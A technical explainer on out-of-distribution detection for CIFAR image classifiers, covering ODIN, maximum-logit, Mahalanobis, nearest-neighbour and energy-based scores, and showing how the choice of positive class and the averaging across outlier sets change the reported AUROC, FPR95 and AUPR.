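The energy score does not remove the problem that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. If the largest logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, the energy falls without limit, so more extreme inputs score as more in-distribution.

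### ODIN

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, still scores each image by its top softmax probability but changes how the network computes that probability.

1. Run the image through the network, divide every logit by a temperature $T$, and apply softmax. Call the largest probability $S(x;T)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the score.
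3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

4. Run the altered image through the network and use $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as the detection score.

The predicted class still comes from the original image, so ODIN does not affect the classifier's accuracy. However, it needs a second pass through the network and a gradient calculation, whereas MSP and energy need only a single pass. Liang and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$ in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this $\varepsilon$ is less than a third of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

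A temperature of 1000 makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The logits (8, 0, 0) then give a top probability of 0.3351, barely above one third. This doesn't matter for detection, which uses only the order of the scores, but the high temperature changes what determines that order. For large $T$,

$$\log S(x;T) \approx -\log K + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar{f}(x)}{T},$$

where $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average logit. The score therefore ranks images by how far the largest logit is above the average. At $T = 1$, by contrast, MSP depends mostly on the logits closest to the largest one.

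An image with logits (10, 8, −6) has an MSP of 0.88, and one with logits (10, 4, 4) has an MSP of 0.995, so the second image looks more familiar by MSP. But the largest logit exceeds the other two by 9 on average in the first image and by only 6 in the second, so the first image scores higher at $T = 1000$. Liang and colleagues show a dog photograph from CIFAR-10 that resembles the first case, with a "cat" logit close to the "dog" logit and much lower logits for vehicles. In a patch cut from a Tiny ImageNet picture, one logit is large and the others are close together, as in the second case.

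"Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks" explains the benefit of a high temperature with two quantities: the average gap between the top logit and the others, and the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger average gap, which raises the score. Among images with the same average gap, familiar ones also tend to have a larger average squared gap, which lowers it. The effect of the squared gap shrinks faster than that of the average gap as $T$ grows, so a high temperature removes most of it. In the paper's experiments, the improvement levelled off above $T = 100$.

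Raising the temperature has the opposite effect on the energy score. Liu and colleagues found that raising $T$ from 1 to 1000 increased the share of outliers that passed as CIFAR-10 images. For large $T$, the negative energy is approximately $T\log K + \bar{f}(x)$, so it ranks images only by their average logit, $\bar{f}(x)$. If that average is similar for in-distribution images and outliers, the score barely separates them.

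ODIN's change to the pixels helps for another reason. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The change raises the score of every image, but it helps detection only if it raises the scores of familiar images more. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images did tend to have larger gradients than most of their outliers, even when the scores were equal beforehand. This is an observation about particular networks and datasets, and the approximation also fails when $\varepsilon$ is too large.

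The size of ODIN's gain varies with the network and the outlier dataset. On cropped Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut the share of outliers accepted by a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet from 39% to 23%, a far smaller improvement than for the DenseNet. On the held-out CIFAR-100 classes, it accepted 81% of outliers, barely better than the 84% accepted by plain MSP.

### Maximum logit

The maximum logit score is $f_{\max}(x)$, with no softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. Such a classifier may divide the probability among several breeds of dog, so an ordinary dog photograph gets a low MSP even though its largest logit can stay high. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the two scores performed almost equally, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for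 the maximum logit. On a classifier trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The maximum logit is closely related to energy. As $T$ approaches 0, the negative energy approaches $f_{\max}(x)$, and at $T = 1$ it exceeds $f_{\max}(x)$ by no more than $\log K$. The two scores can still rank images differently. If two images have logits (9, 9, 1) and (9.5, 0, 0), the maximum logit is higher for the second, but the negative energy at $T = 1$ is higher for the first. Such disagreements seem to be rare on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC over six outlier sets of 89.9% for the maximum logit and 90.0% for energy.

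The table gives all four logit-based scores for the examples above. The ODIN column uses only temperature scaling, because changing the pixels requires an actual network.

| Logits | MSP | Energy | Maximum logit | Top probability at $T = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.00 | 10 | 0.3352 |
| (6, −2, −3) | 0.9995 | −6.00 | 6 | 0.3352 |
| (9, 9, 1) | 0.50 | −9.69 | 9 | 0.3342 |
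| (8, 0, 0) | 0.999 | −8.00 | 8 | 0.3351 |

MSP and the high-temperature score agree on every pair here because neither depends on the overall level of the logits. Energy and the maximum logit also agree with each other.

### Distances between features

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a longer list of numbers, the features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features per image but only ten logits for CIFAR-10, so the features can hold information that is missing from the logits. Feature-based scores measure how far a test image's features lie from those of the training images.

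Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It treats each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of features $h(x)$, with its own mean $\mu_c$ but a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The matrix describes how features vary around their class means, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing it with the covariance of the whole dataset, which would also include the differences between classes. The distance to the nearest class is

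$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

and a large distance suggests an outlier. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which training images vary a lot, so a deviation counts for more where the training images are all alike. The full method also changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, repeats the calculation at several layers, and combines the results with weights from a logistic regression. Liu and colleagues used only the second-to-last layer, so "Mahalanobis" can refer to quite different detectors.

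Nearest-neighbour detection does not assume any shape for the clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the features of all the training images, scale each feature vector to length 1, and measure the distance from a test image to its $k$-th closest training image. They use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. A short distance means that many training images lie nearby, so the score is a rough estimate of the density of features rather than pixels. The scaling is essential because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors. Without it, two familiar images can be far apart just because their vectors are long, while outliers with short vectors lie close together. In an experiment with ImageNet, a much larger image collection, scaling reduced the share of outliers accepted as familiar by 61 percentage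 points.

Sun and colleagues justify dropping the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test, which rejected it for the features of each class. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject the assumption because of small departures that would hardly affect detection. Their direct comparison of the two scores is more informative. On the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of outliers on average and the Mahalanobis score 38%. But Mahalanobis was better on three of the five outlier sets, with 9% against 28% on SVHN, 6% against 25% on iSUN and 23% against 27% on Textures. Its average was worse because it accepted 68% of LSUN-Crop images and 84% of Places365 images.

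The choice between features and logits can also reverse which outliers are harder to detect. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the feature-based Mahalanobis score accepted 15% of Textures images as in-distribution, compared with 53% for the logit-based energy score. On LSUN-Crop, the rates were 39% for Mahalanobis and 8% for energy.

### Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning

All the scores so far have to make do with a network that has learned only to tell its own classes apart. Outlier Exposure, the training method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds a term for outliers to the loss. The version for use with MSP is

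$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images, $x'$ is a training outlier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, the logits (0, 0, 0) cost 1.10 and (8, 0, 0) cost 5.33, so the network learns to avoid confident answers on the outliers. After training, the detector uses ordinary MSP.

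For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues trained an existing classifier for 10 more epochs (passes through the training data) with $\lambda = 0.5$. They took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset CIFAR was drawn from, after removing the CIFAR images. The general method does not depend on MSP. For models that estimate density directly, they replaced the second term with one that makes outliers less probable than familiar images.

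The MSP version has the same blind spot as MSP. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither term, so the overall level of the logits remains free. Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning fixes that level. It adds to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1, the loss

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big].$$

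A familiar image has no penalty if its energy is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and a training outlier has none if its energy is above $m_{\text{out}}$. For CIFAR-10, the best values were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. The CIFAR-10 image from the earlier example, with an energy of −11.19, would have a penalty of $11.81^2 \approx 139$ before weighting. A training outlier with the SVHN image's energy of −7.11 would have a penalty of $2.11^2 \approx 4.5$. Training on this pair would therefore mainly push the familiar image's energy down.

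The correct margins for reimplementing the method are in Liu and colleagues' appendix, because their main text swaps the two ranges of candidate values. With $m_{\text{in}} = -5$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -23$, every image with an energy between those values would satisfy both conditions, so the loss would not train the network to separate the groups.

Unlike post-hoc scores, fine-tuning can change the classifier's accuracy. The effect was small in Liu and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 5.2% before fine-tuning, 5.3% after Outlier Exposure and 4.9% after energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 24.0% to 24.3% after Outlier Exposure and to 24.6% after energy fine-tuning.

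The density argument is even weaker for energy fine-tuning. With a fixed network, $Z$ is constant, so it does not affect the ranking. But Wu and colleagues point out that $Z$ changes with the weights, so lowering the energy of familiar images does not necessarily raise their density. They estimated $Z$ from a collection of benchmark images and found that it fluctuated strongly during fine-tuning. Their alternative loss uses the difference in energy between one training image and a distorted copy (e.g. rotated or blurred) of another, so that $Z$ cancels out.

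With distorted images in place of real outliers, the two kinds of loss led to almost the same share of test outliers being accepted on CIFAR-10, 15.6% with fixed margins and 15.3% with energy differences. On CIFAR-100, energy differences lowered the share from 49.8% to 39.3%, but raised it from 63% to 70% when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images. A detector needs only a gap between the energies of two groups, and fixed margins can create one whether or not energy tracks density.

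## From scores to FPR95, AUROC and AUPR

A CIFAR test produces two lists of network scores, one for the ID images and one for the outliers. AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR measure how much the two lists overlap. AUROC has one agreed definition, and almost every paper reports it. FPR95 and AUPR depend on which group a paper calls "positive", so two papers can report very different values for the same lists.

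### Computing the metrics from two lists

Suppose higher scores mean "more in-distribution", as with MSP and negative energy. Five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2, and five outliers score 6, 5, 4, 1 and 0. A threshold of 3 accepts four of the five ID images and three of the five outliers. A threshold of 7 accepts three ID images and no outliers.

Liang and colleagues call the ID images positive. The share of ID images that the detector accepts is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of outliers that it accepts is the false positive rate (FPR). Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the chance that a random ID image outscores a random outlier, with ties counting half:

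$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{ID}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{ID}} = s_{\text{out}}).$$

The example has 25 pairs of an ID image and an outlier. The three highest-scoring ID images score above all five outliers, and the other two score above only the outliers with scores of 1 and 0. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 19 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 76%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so MSP and its logarithm have the same AUROC. A value below 50% means the order is mostly backwards. Hendrycks and colleagues found an extreme case with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, it tended to give SVHN images higher probabilities than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC as a detector was 15.8%.

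FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Five images are too few to set a threshold at 95%, so this example uses 80%. A threshold of 3 accepts 80% of the ID images and 60% of the outliers, so the false positive rate is 60%.

Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which averages the two kinds of mistake at the same threshold:

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR}.$$

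Detection error at 95% TPR equals 2.5% plus half of FPR95, so even a perfect detector scores 2.5%, and the metric adds no information beyond FPR95.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of true positives among all the images that the detector labels positive, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. A common way to estimate AUPR is to rank the images from most to least positive-looking and average the precision at each true positive. With ID images as the positives, the precisions in the example are 1, 1, 1, 4/7 and 5/8, which average 84%. With outliers as the positives, the ranking starts from the lowest score, and the precisions are 1, 1, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7, which average 80%.

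### Two meanings of FPR95

AUROC stays the same when the outliers become the positive class, because it measures how often an ID image outscores an outlier, which doesn't depend on which class is called positive. FPR95 changes, as the example shows. To catch four of the five outliers, the detector must flag every image that scores 5 or less. It also flags the ID images that score 3 and 2, so the false positive rate is 40%, compared with 60% when the ID images were the positive class.

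Both conventions are in wide use on CIFAR.

| | ID images positive | Outliers positive |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | Liang and colleagues (ODIN), Liu and colleagues (energy) | Hendrycks and colleagues (Outlier Exposure), Zhang and colleagues (OpenOOD v1.5) |
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of ID images | Flags 95% of outliers |
| Meaning of FPR95 | Share of outliers accepted | Share of ID images flagged |
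| Images needed to set the threshold | ID images only | Outliers from the test set |

Zhang and colleagues treat out-of-distribution images as the positive class on the grounds that machine learning usually treats anomalous cases as positive, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. They also cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent. Treating in-distribution images as positive is natural for a detector meant to accept familiar images.

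The size of the difference depends on the shapes of the two lists. Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the outlier scores follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The difference between a random ID score and a random outlier score then has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{1.118}\right) = \Phi(1.79) \approx 96.3\%,$$

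where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

With ID images as the positives, the threshold must accept 95% of them. Since 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, the threshold is $2 - 1.645 = 0.355$. That is 0.71 standard deviations above the outliers' mean, so about 24% of the outliers score higher, and this fraction is the FPR95.

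With outliers as the positives, the threshold must lie above 95% of their scores, at $0 + 1.645 \times 0.5 \approx 0.82$. This is 1.18 standard deviations below the ID mean, so about 12% of the ID images score lower and count as false positives. The resulting FPR95 is half the value obtained with ID images as the positives, for the same detector and the same images.

Swapping the two standard deviations would also swap the results, giving 12% when ID images are positive and 24% when outliers are, so neither convention is stricter in general. The error tends to be larger when the 95% requirement applies to the group with the longer tail towards the other group, because the threshold must move far to include that tail.

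The conventions also suit different practical purposes. Someone deploying a classifier can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, as Liu and colleagues recommend, because ID images are available in advance. The same threshold then applies to SVHN, Textures and every other outlier set. A threshold that catches 95% of outliers changes with the outlier set, and nobody could set it without knowing what the outliers will be. Its FPR95 is better read as the false alarm rate that comes with catching nearly all outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the metric on the grounds that some users need to catch almost all anomalies.

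### One network in two papers

The Outlier Exposure and energy papers allow an unusually direct comparison because both tested MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and report a test error of 5.16% before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues built on the Outlier Exposure code, so they probably used the same trained network. The table gives the published MSP results, in percent, for the three outlier sets that the papers clearly share. The first figure in each cell is from Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat outliers as positive, and the second is from Liu and colleagues, who treat ID images as positive.

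| Training set | Outliers | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8 / 91.89 | 28.8 / 48.49 | 66.9 / 98.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.4 / 88.50 | 42.8 / 59.28 | 58.4 / 97.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 87.8 / 88.20 | 47.5 / 59.48 | 57.5 / 97.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4 / 71.44 | 69.3 / 84.59 | 30.7 / 92.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 73.8 / 73.34 | 71.5 / 83.29 | 33.3 / 92.89 |
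| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 74.2 / 73.78 | 70.4 / 82.84 | 33.8 / 93.29 |

The two papers' AUROC values differ by at most half a point, which small differences in the sampled images could explain. FPR95 differs by 12 to 20 points, and AUPR by 31 points or more. No fixed correction would convert one paper's FPR95 into the other's, because the gap on CIFAR-10 is 20 points for SVHN but 12 for Places365.

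FPR95 is higher in every row when ID images are the positives, so the ID scores probably have the longer tail. Histograms in the energy paper show MSP values for CIFAR-10 images concentrated near 1. The low tail likely contains images that are hard for the network to classify, including many of the 5% that it misclassifies. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images has to lie in this tail, and many outliers score above that threshold.

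Mixing the two conventions can reverse a conclusion. Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 35.59% on SVHN for the energy score, which looks worse than the 28.8% for MSP in the Outlier Exposure paper. But under the energy paper's convention, MSP gets 48.49%, so energy is about 13 points better. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing OpenOOD's FPR95 with the values in the ODIN and energy papers.

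### Why AUPR depends on the mixture

The number of outliers in a test does not systematically change TPR or FPR, but it does change precision, which compares the two groups directly. If the test contains $r$ negative images for every positive one, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + r \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

If the test in the earlier ten-image example contained five copies of each ID image and one of each outlier, AUROC would still be 76%, and both kinds of false positive rate would stay the same. AUPR with ID images as the positives would rise from 84% to 95%. With outliers as the positives, it would fall from 80% to 57%, because each ID image that the detector wrongly flags would count five times.

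Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID images. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of positives at every threshold, so at this ratio its AUPR is about 17% if the outliers are the positives and 83% if the ID images are. With outliers as positives, an AUPR of 30.7% for SVHN against CIFAR-100 is therefore better than guessing, though it looks poor. Liu and colleagues report 92.93% with ID images as positives, which is only about ten points above guessing if they used the same ratio.

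The published AUPR of 92.93% suggests that the evaluation used five ID images per outlier. If ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the AUROC is 71.44%, AUPR with ID images as the positives is about 92% at that ratio, but only about 70% with equal numbers of each. Using all 26,032 SVHN test images would lower it further.

Liang and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of ID images and outliers, and reported AUPR with each group as the positive class. Their results show that the choice matters even without an imbalance. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with plain MSP and Gaussian noise as the outliers, AUPR was 90.2% with ID images as the positives and 70.9% with outliers. In the normal example, where the AUROC is 96.3%, five ID images per outlier would give an AUPR of about 99% with ID images as the positives and 78% with outliers.

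AUPR also has a narrow range when ID images are the positive class and outnumber OOD images. Random guessing scores 83%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 by 18 points, while the average AUPR went from 97.92% to 97.83%.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AUPR when anomalies are rare, because it takes their frequency into account. This helps only if outliers are about as frequent in the test as in practice, and one in six images may be far too many. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers in the normal example, the detector also flags 12% of ID images. If one image in six is an outlier, 61% of the flagged images are outliers, but if one in a hundred is, only 7% are. A user who knows roughly how common outliers will be can calculate this percentage from TPR and FPR with the formula above.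 AUPR can't be converted this way because it averages over thresholds at one fixed ratio.

### Repeated draws and evaluation code

Both papers sampled outliers repeatedly. Liu and colleagues averaged each result over ten random batches and say they took this from Outlier Exposure, whose tables give results of "10 runs". Averaging makes the result depend less on which outliers were sampled. It does not measure how much the result would change with a newly trained network, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed.

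Results can vary widely between networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets of the same depth and width on CIFAR-10, using code that two other research groups had published for their own detection methods. With plain MSP, one network had an average FPR95 of 49.3% and an AUROC of 84.4%, while the other had 32.3% and 88.1%. Both tests used the same detection score, outlier datasets and convention, so differences in training probably account for most of the 17-point gap in FPR95. Reporting FPR95 to two decimal places therefore suggests far more precision than such a test has.

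Software libraries also differ on which class is positive. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels outliers 1 and ID images 0, while the detectors library does the opposite. torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* requires the user to specify the positive class. In *metric utils*, a file of evaluation code on GitHub, the function takes one list of positive scores and one of negative scores, so the convention depends on the order in which the researcher passes them. Someone reproducing a result would have to check the line that calls the function.

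Changing the positive class also means reversing the sign of every score, since a high score has to indicate the positive class. The code in detectors computes AUPR both ways from the same scores without reversing them, so one of the two values must come from a backwards ranking. For two perfectly separated groups of equal size, that value would be about 31% instead of 100%. An AUPR below the guessing level alongside a high AUROC is a good reason to look for this error.

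A smaller difference is how programs compute the area under the precision-recall curve. *metric utils* averages precision over the steps in recall, while detectors joins the points with straight lines. With thousands of images and few tied scores, the two methods give nearly the same number.

### What each metric hides

AUROC is the average share of ID images a detector accepts, taken over all outlier acceptance rates from 0% to 100% with equal weight. Half of the weight falls on thresholds that accept more than half of the outliers, which few users would choose. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still fail at every threshold that matters to a particular user.

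In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, for example, MSP on the Wide ResNet had an AUROC of 84.3% on Gaussian noise. But the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepted 99.2% of the noise, whereas accepting images at random would have let through 95%. This is probably because the noise images all get similar, middling scores. If they had exactly the same score, with 16% of the CIFAR-100 images below it, AUROC would be 84%, and accepting 95% of the CIFAR-100 images would mean accepting all of the noise. Yet a threshold just above that score would catch every noise image and flag only 16% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the same detector would have an FPR95 of 16% under the convention of Outlier Exposure and OpenOOD.

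FPR95 has the opposite weakness, since it measures performance at only one threshold. In the normal example, 24% of outliers pass when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, 8% when it accepts 90%, and 74% when it accepts 99%. The choice of 95% is arbitrary, and a medical system and a photo-sorting app would need different thresholds. FPR95 also depends on relatively few images. With 10,000 ID images, the 500 lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

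Because of these differences, AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which method is better. On Textures, Liu and colleagues' energy score accepted fewer outliers than MSP at the 95% threshold but had the lower AUROC. The two ROC curves must therefore cross, with energy better at 95% and MSP better over enough of the remaining range to have the higher average. For SVHN against CIFAR-100, energy instead had the higher AUROC (73.99% to MSP's 71.44%) but accepted slightly more outliers at the threshold (85.82% to 84.59%). Reporting both metrics or plotting the curves would reveal such cases.

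None of the three standard metrics shows how far apart the scores are. If every ID image had an MSP above 0.995 and every outlier one just below it, AUROC would be 100%, although a tiny shift in the scores could ruin the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric that does respond to distance, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). Their code page, *beyond AUROC* (2023), gives an example, and pytorch-ood also implements the metric. Here a higher score means "more likely an outlier", and the scores need a common scale, such as 0 to 1, for a comparison between methods to make sense. AUTC plots each of the two error rates against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

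$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right).$$

FPR is the share of ID images flagged, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of outliers missed. Lower values are better.

The example on the code page prints AUTC and both fixed-threshold errors, which makes the convention clear. It draws 500 ID scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and 500 outlier scores with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. Apart from scale and direction, these are the same distributions as in the normal example, so the errors should be near 24% and 12%. The printed errors are 35% and 24%, with an AUROC of 94.3%, so the output probably comes from different data.

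The formula for AUTC simplifies. The area under the FPR curve equals the average ID score $\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$, and the area under the FNR curve equals 1 minus the average outlier score $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{out}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ID}})}{2}.$$

AUTC is thus another form of the gap between two averages, and it depends heavily on how the scores are mapped to the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two ID images score 0 and 0.01 and two outliers score 0.02 and 0.03. Stretching these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives an AUTC of 0.17. If the last outlier scored 1 instead of 0.03, it would be far easier to detect, but the other three scores would be close together near 0 after scaling, and AUTC would worsen to 0.25. MSP and its logarithm would also generally have different AUTC values, although they rank all images identically.

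## How results are averaged across outlier datasets

A CIFAR paper usually tests its detector on several outlier datasets and gets one AUROC and one FPR95 for each. Abstracts and later comparisons mostly quote the average. For results $r_1, \dots, r_M$ on $M$ outlier sets, this is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_M}{M}.$$

Every set has the same weight in the average, whatever its size. If researchers pooled all the available images from the six sets of Liu and colleagues, Places365 would supply about 84% of them, and the overall result would be close to the one for Places365 alone. Equal weights prevent this, but they give scenes two thirds of the weight, because four of the six sets contain photographs of scenes. Two of those four come from the same 10,000 LSUN pictures. Digits and textures have one sixth of the weight each.

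### What the average measures

For AUROC, the average has an exact meaning. Suppose someone picks one of the $M$ sets at random and then picks a random image from it. The chance that a random ID image outscores this outlier is the average of the chances for the separate sets, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{AUROC}_m.$$

The average AUROC is thus the AUROC against a mixture that contains equal shares of every outlier set.

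Average FPR95 has the same property only if the threshold is chosen using the ID images, as in the ODIN and energy papers. The threshold is then the same for every outlier dataset, and the share of the mixture that passes is the average of the separate shares. If the threshold is chosen using the outliers instead, it differs between datasets, so the average does not describe a single detector with one fixed threshold.

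Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 3 for ID images, 0 for easy outliers and 2 for hard outliers. A threshold of about 1.36 accepts 95% of the ID images, 9% of the easy outliers and 74% of the hard ones. The average FPR95 is 41%, the same as for an equal mixture of the two kinds of outliers.

If the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, it is about 1.64 for the easy set and 3.64 for the hard set. These thresholds flag 9% and 74% of the ID images, so the average is again 41%. But a single threshold that catches 95% of the two sets combined is about 3.28, and it flags 61% of the ID images.

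In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) compared MSP with their own method, which gives the network an extra output that estimates its own confidence. They tested on each of Liang and colleagues' five sets of natural images separately, then on all 48,925 images together. They argue that the pooled test is closest to real use because one threshold has to work for every kind of outlier. The table compares their pooled MSP results for CIFAR-10 with means recalculated from their five separate results. All values are percentages.

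| Metric | DenseNet, mean of five | DenseNet, pooled | Wide ResNet, mean of five | Wide ResNet, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AUROC | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| AUPR, ID images positive | 95.5 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 73.3 |
| AUPR, outliers positive | 92.0 | 98.3 | 91.9 | 98.1 |

FPR95 and AUROC are the same whether the five outlier sets are tested separately and averaged or pooled into one test, as expected mathematically. DeVries and Taylor set the FPR95 threshold on ID images, so their separate tests already used the same threshold for all five sets. AUPR changes greatly because the pooled test has almost five outliers for every CIFAR image, while each separate test has about one.

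The DenseNet's detection error was 11.6% whether the five sets were pooled or tested separately, probably because its scores were similar on all of them. Pooling could have changed the error, because their version of the metric uses the best possible threshold, and separate tests allow a different one for each set.

The choice of weights matters most when two methods each win on some sets. If $d_m$ is the difference between the methods on set $m$ and $w_m$ is the weight of that set, the difference between their averages is

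$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m d_m, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_M = 1.$$

If no weight is negative, this sum lies between the smallest and the largest $d_m$. A method that wins on every set therefore has the better average under any such weights. If each method wins on some sets, either can have the better average, depending on the weights.

### The six sets of the energy paper

The next table gives the results Liu and colleagues published for their CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, in percent. Each cell lists MSP first and energy second. ID images are the positive class. The last three rows were recalculated from the per-set results and do not appear in the paper.

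| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 / 52.79 | 88.50 / 85.22 | 97.16 / 95.41 |
| SVHN | 48.49 / 35.59 | 91.89 / 90.96 | 98.27 / 97.64 |
| Places365 | 59.48 / 40.14 | 88.20 / 89.89 | 97.10 / 97.30 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 / 8.26 | 95.65 / 98.35 | 99.13 / 99.66 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 / 27.58 | 91.37 / 94.24 | 98.12 / 98.67 |
| iSUN | 56.03 / 33.68 | 89.83 / 92.62 | 97.74 / 98.27 |
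| Published average | 51.04 / 33.01 | 90.90 / 91.88 | 97.92 / 97.83 |
| Without LSUN-Resize and iSUN | 49.51 / 34.20 | 91.06 / 91.11 | 97.92 / 97.50 |
| Without LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN | 55.75 / 42.84 | 89.53 / 88.69 | 97.51 / 96.78 |
| Equal weight for textures, digits and scenes | 52.46 / 38.60 | 90.55 / 89.99 | 97.82 / 97.18 |

In the published averages, energy is better by 18.0 points of FPR95 but by only 1.0 point of AUROC. The abstract quotes the FPR95 figure.

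This list shares only Textures, SVHN and Places365 with OpenOOD. On these three sets alone, energy's advantage in FPR95 falls to 12.9 points, and MSP has the higher AUROC, 89.5% to 88.7%. The other three sets are all scenes, and two of them, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, are suspect because of how their images were shrunk. If only those two are left out, energy and MSP tie in AUROC.

The AUROC ranking also reverses when all six datasets are kept and textures, digits and scenes each count for one third. Nothing about the task makes these weights less reasonable than one sixth for each dataset. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on dropping datasets, which could be seen as just as arbitrary as including them.

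The FPR95 result is more robust. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on every outlier set, by 6.5 to 24.6 points, so its average would be lower under any weighting. Its AUROC was 3.3 points worse on Textures and 2.9 points better on LSUN-Resize, so the average difference could fall anywhere between those values, depending on the weights. The data therefore support the claim that energy accepts fewer outliers at the 95% threshold on this network, but not a general claim that it separates in-distribution images from outliers better.

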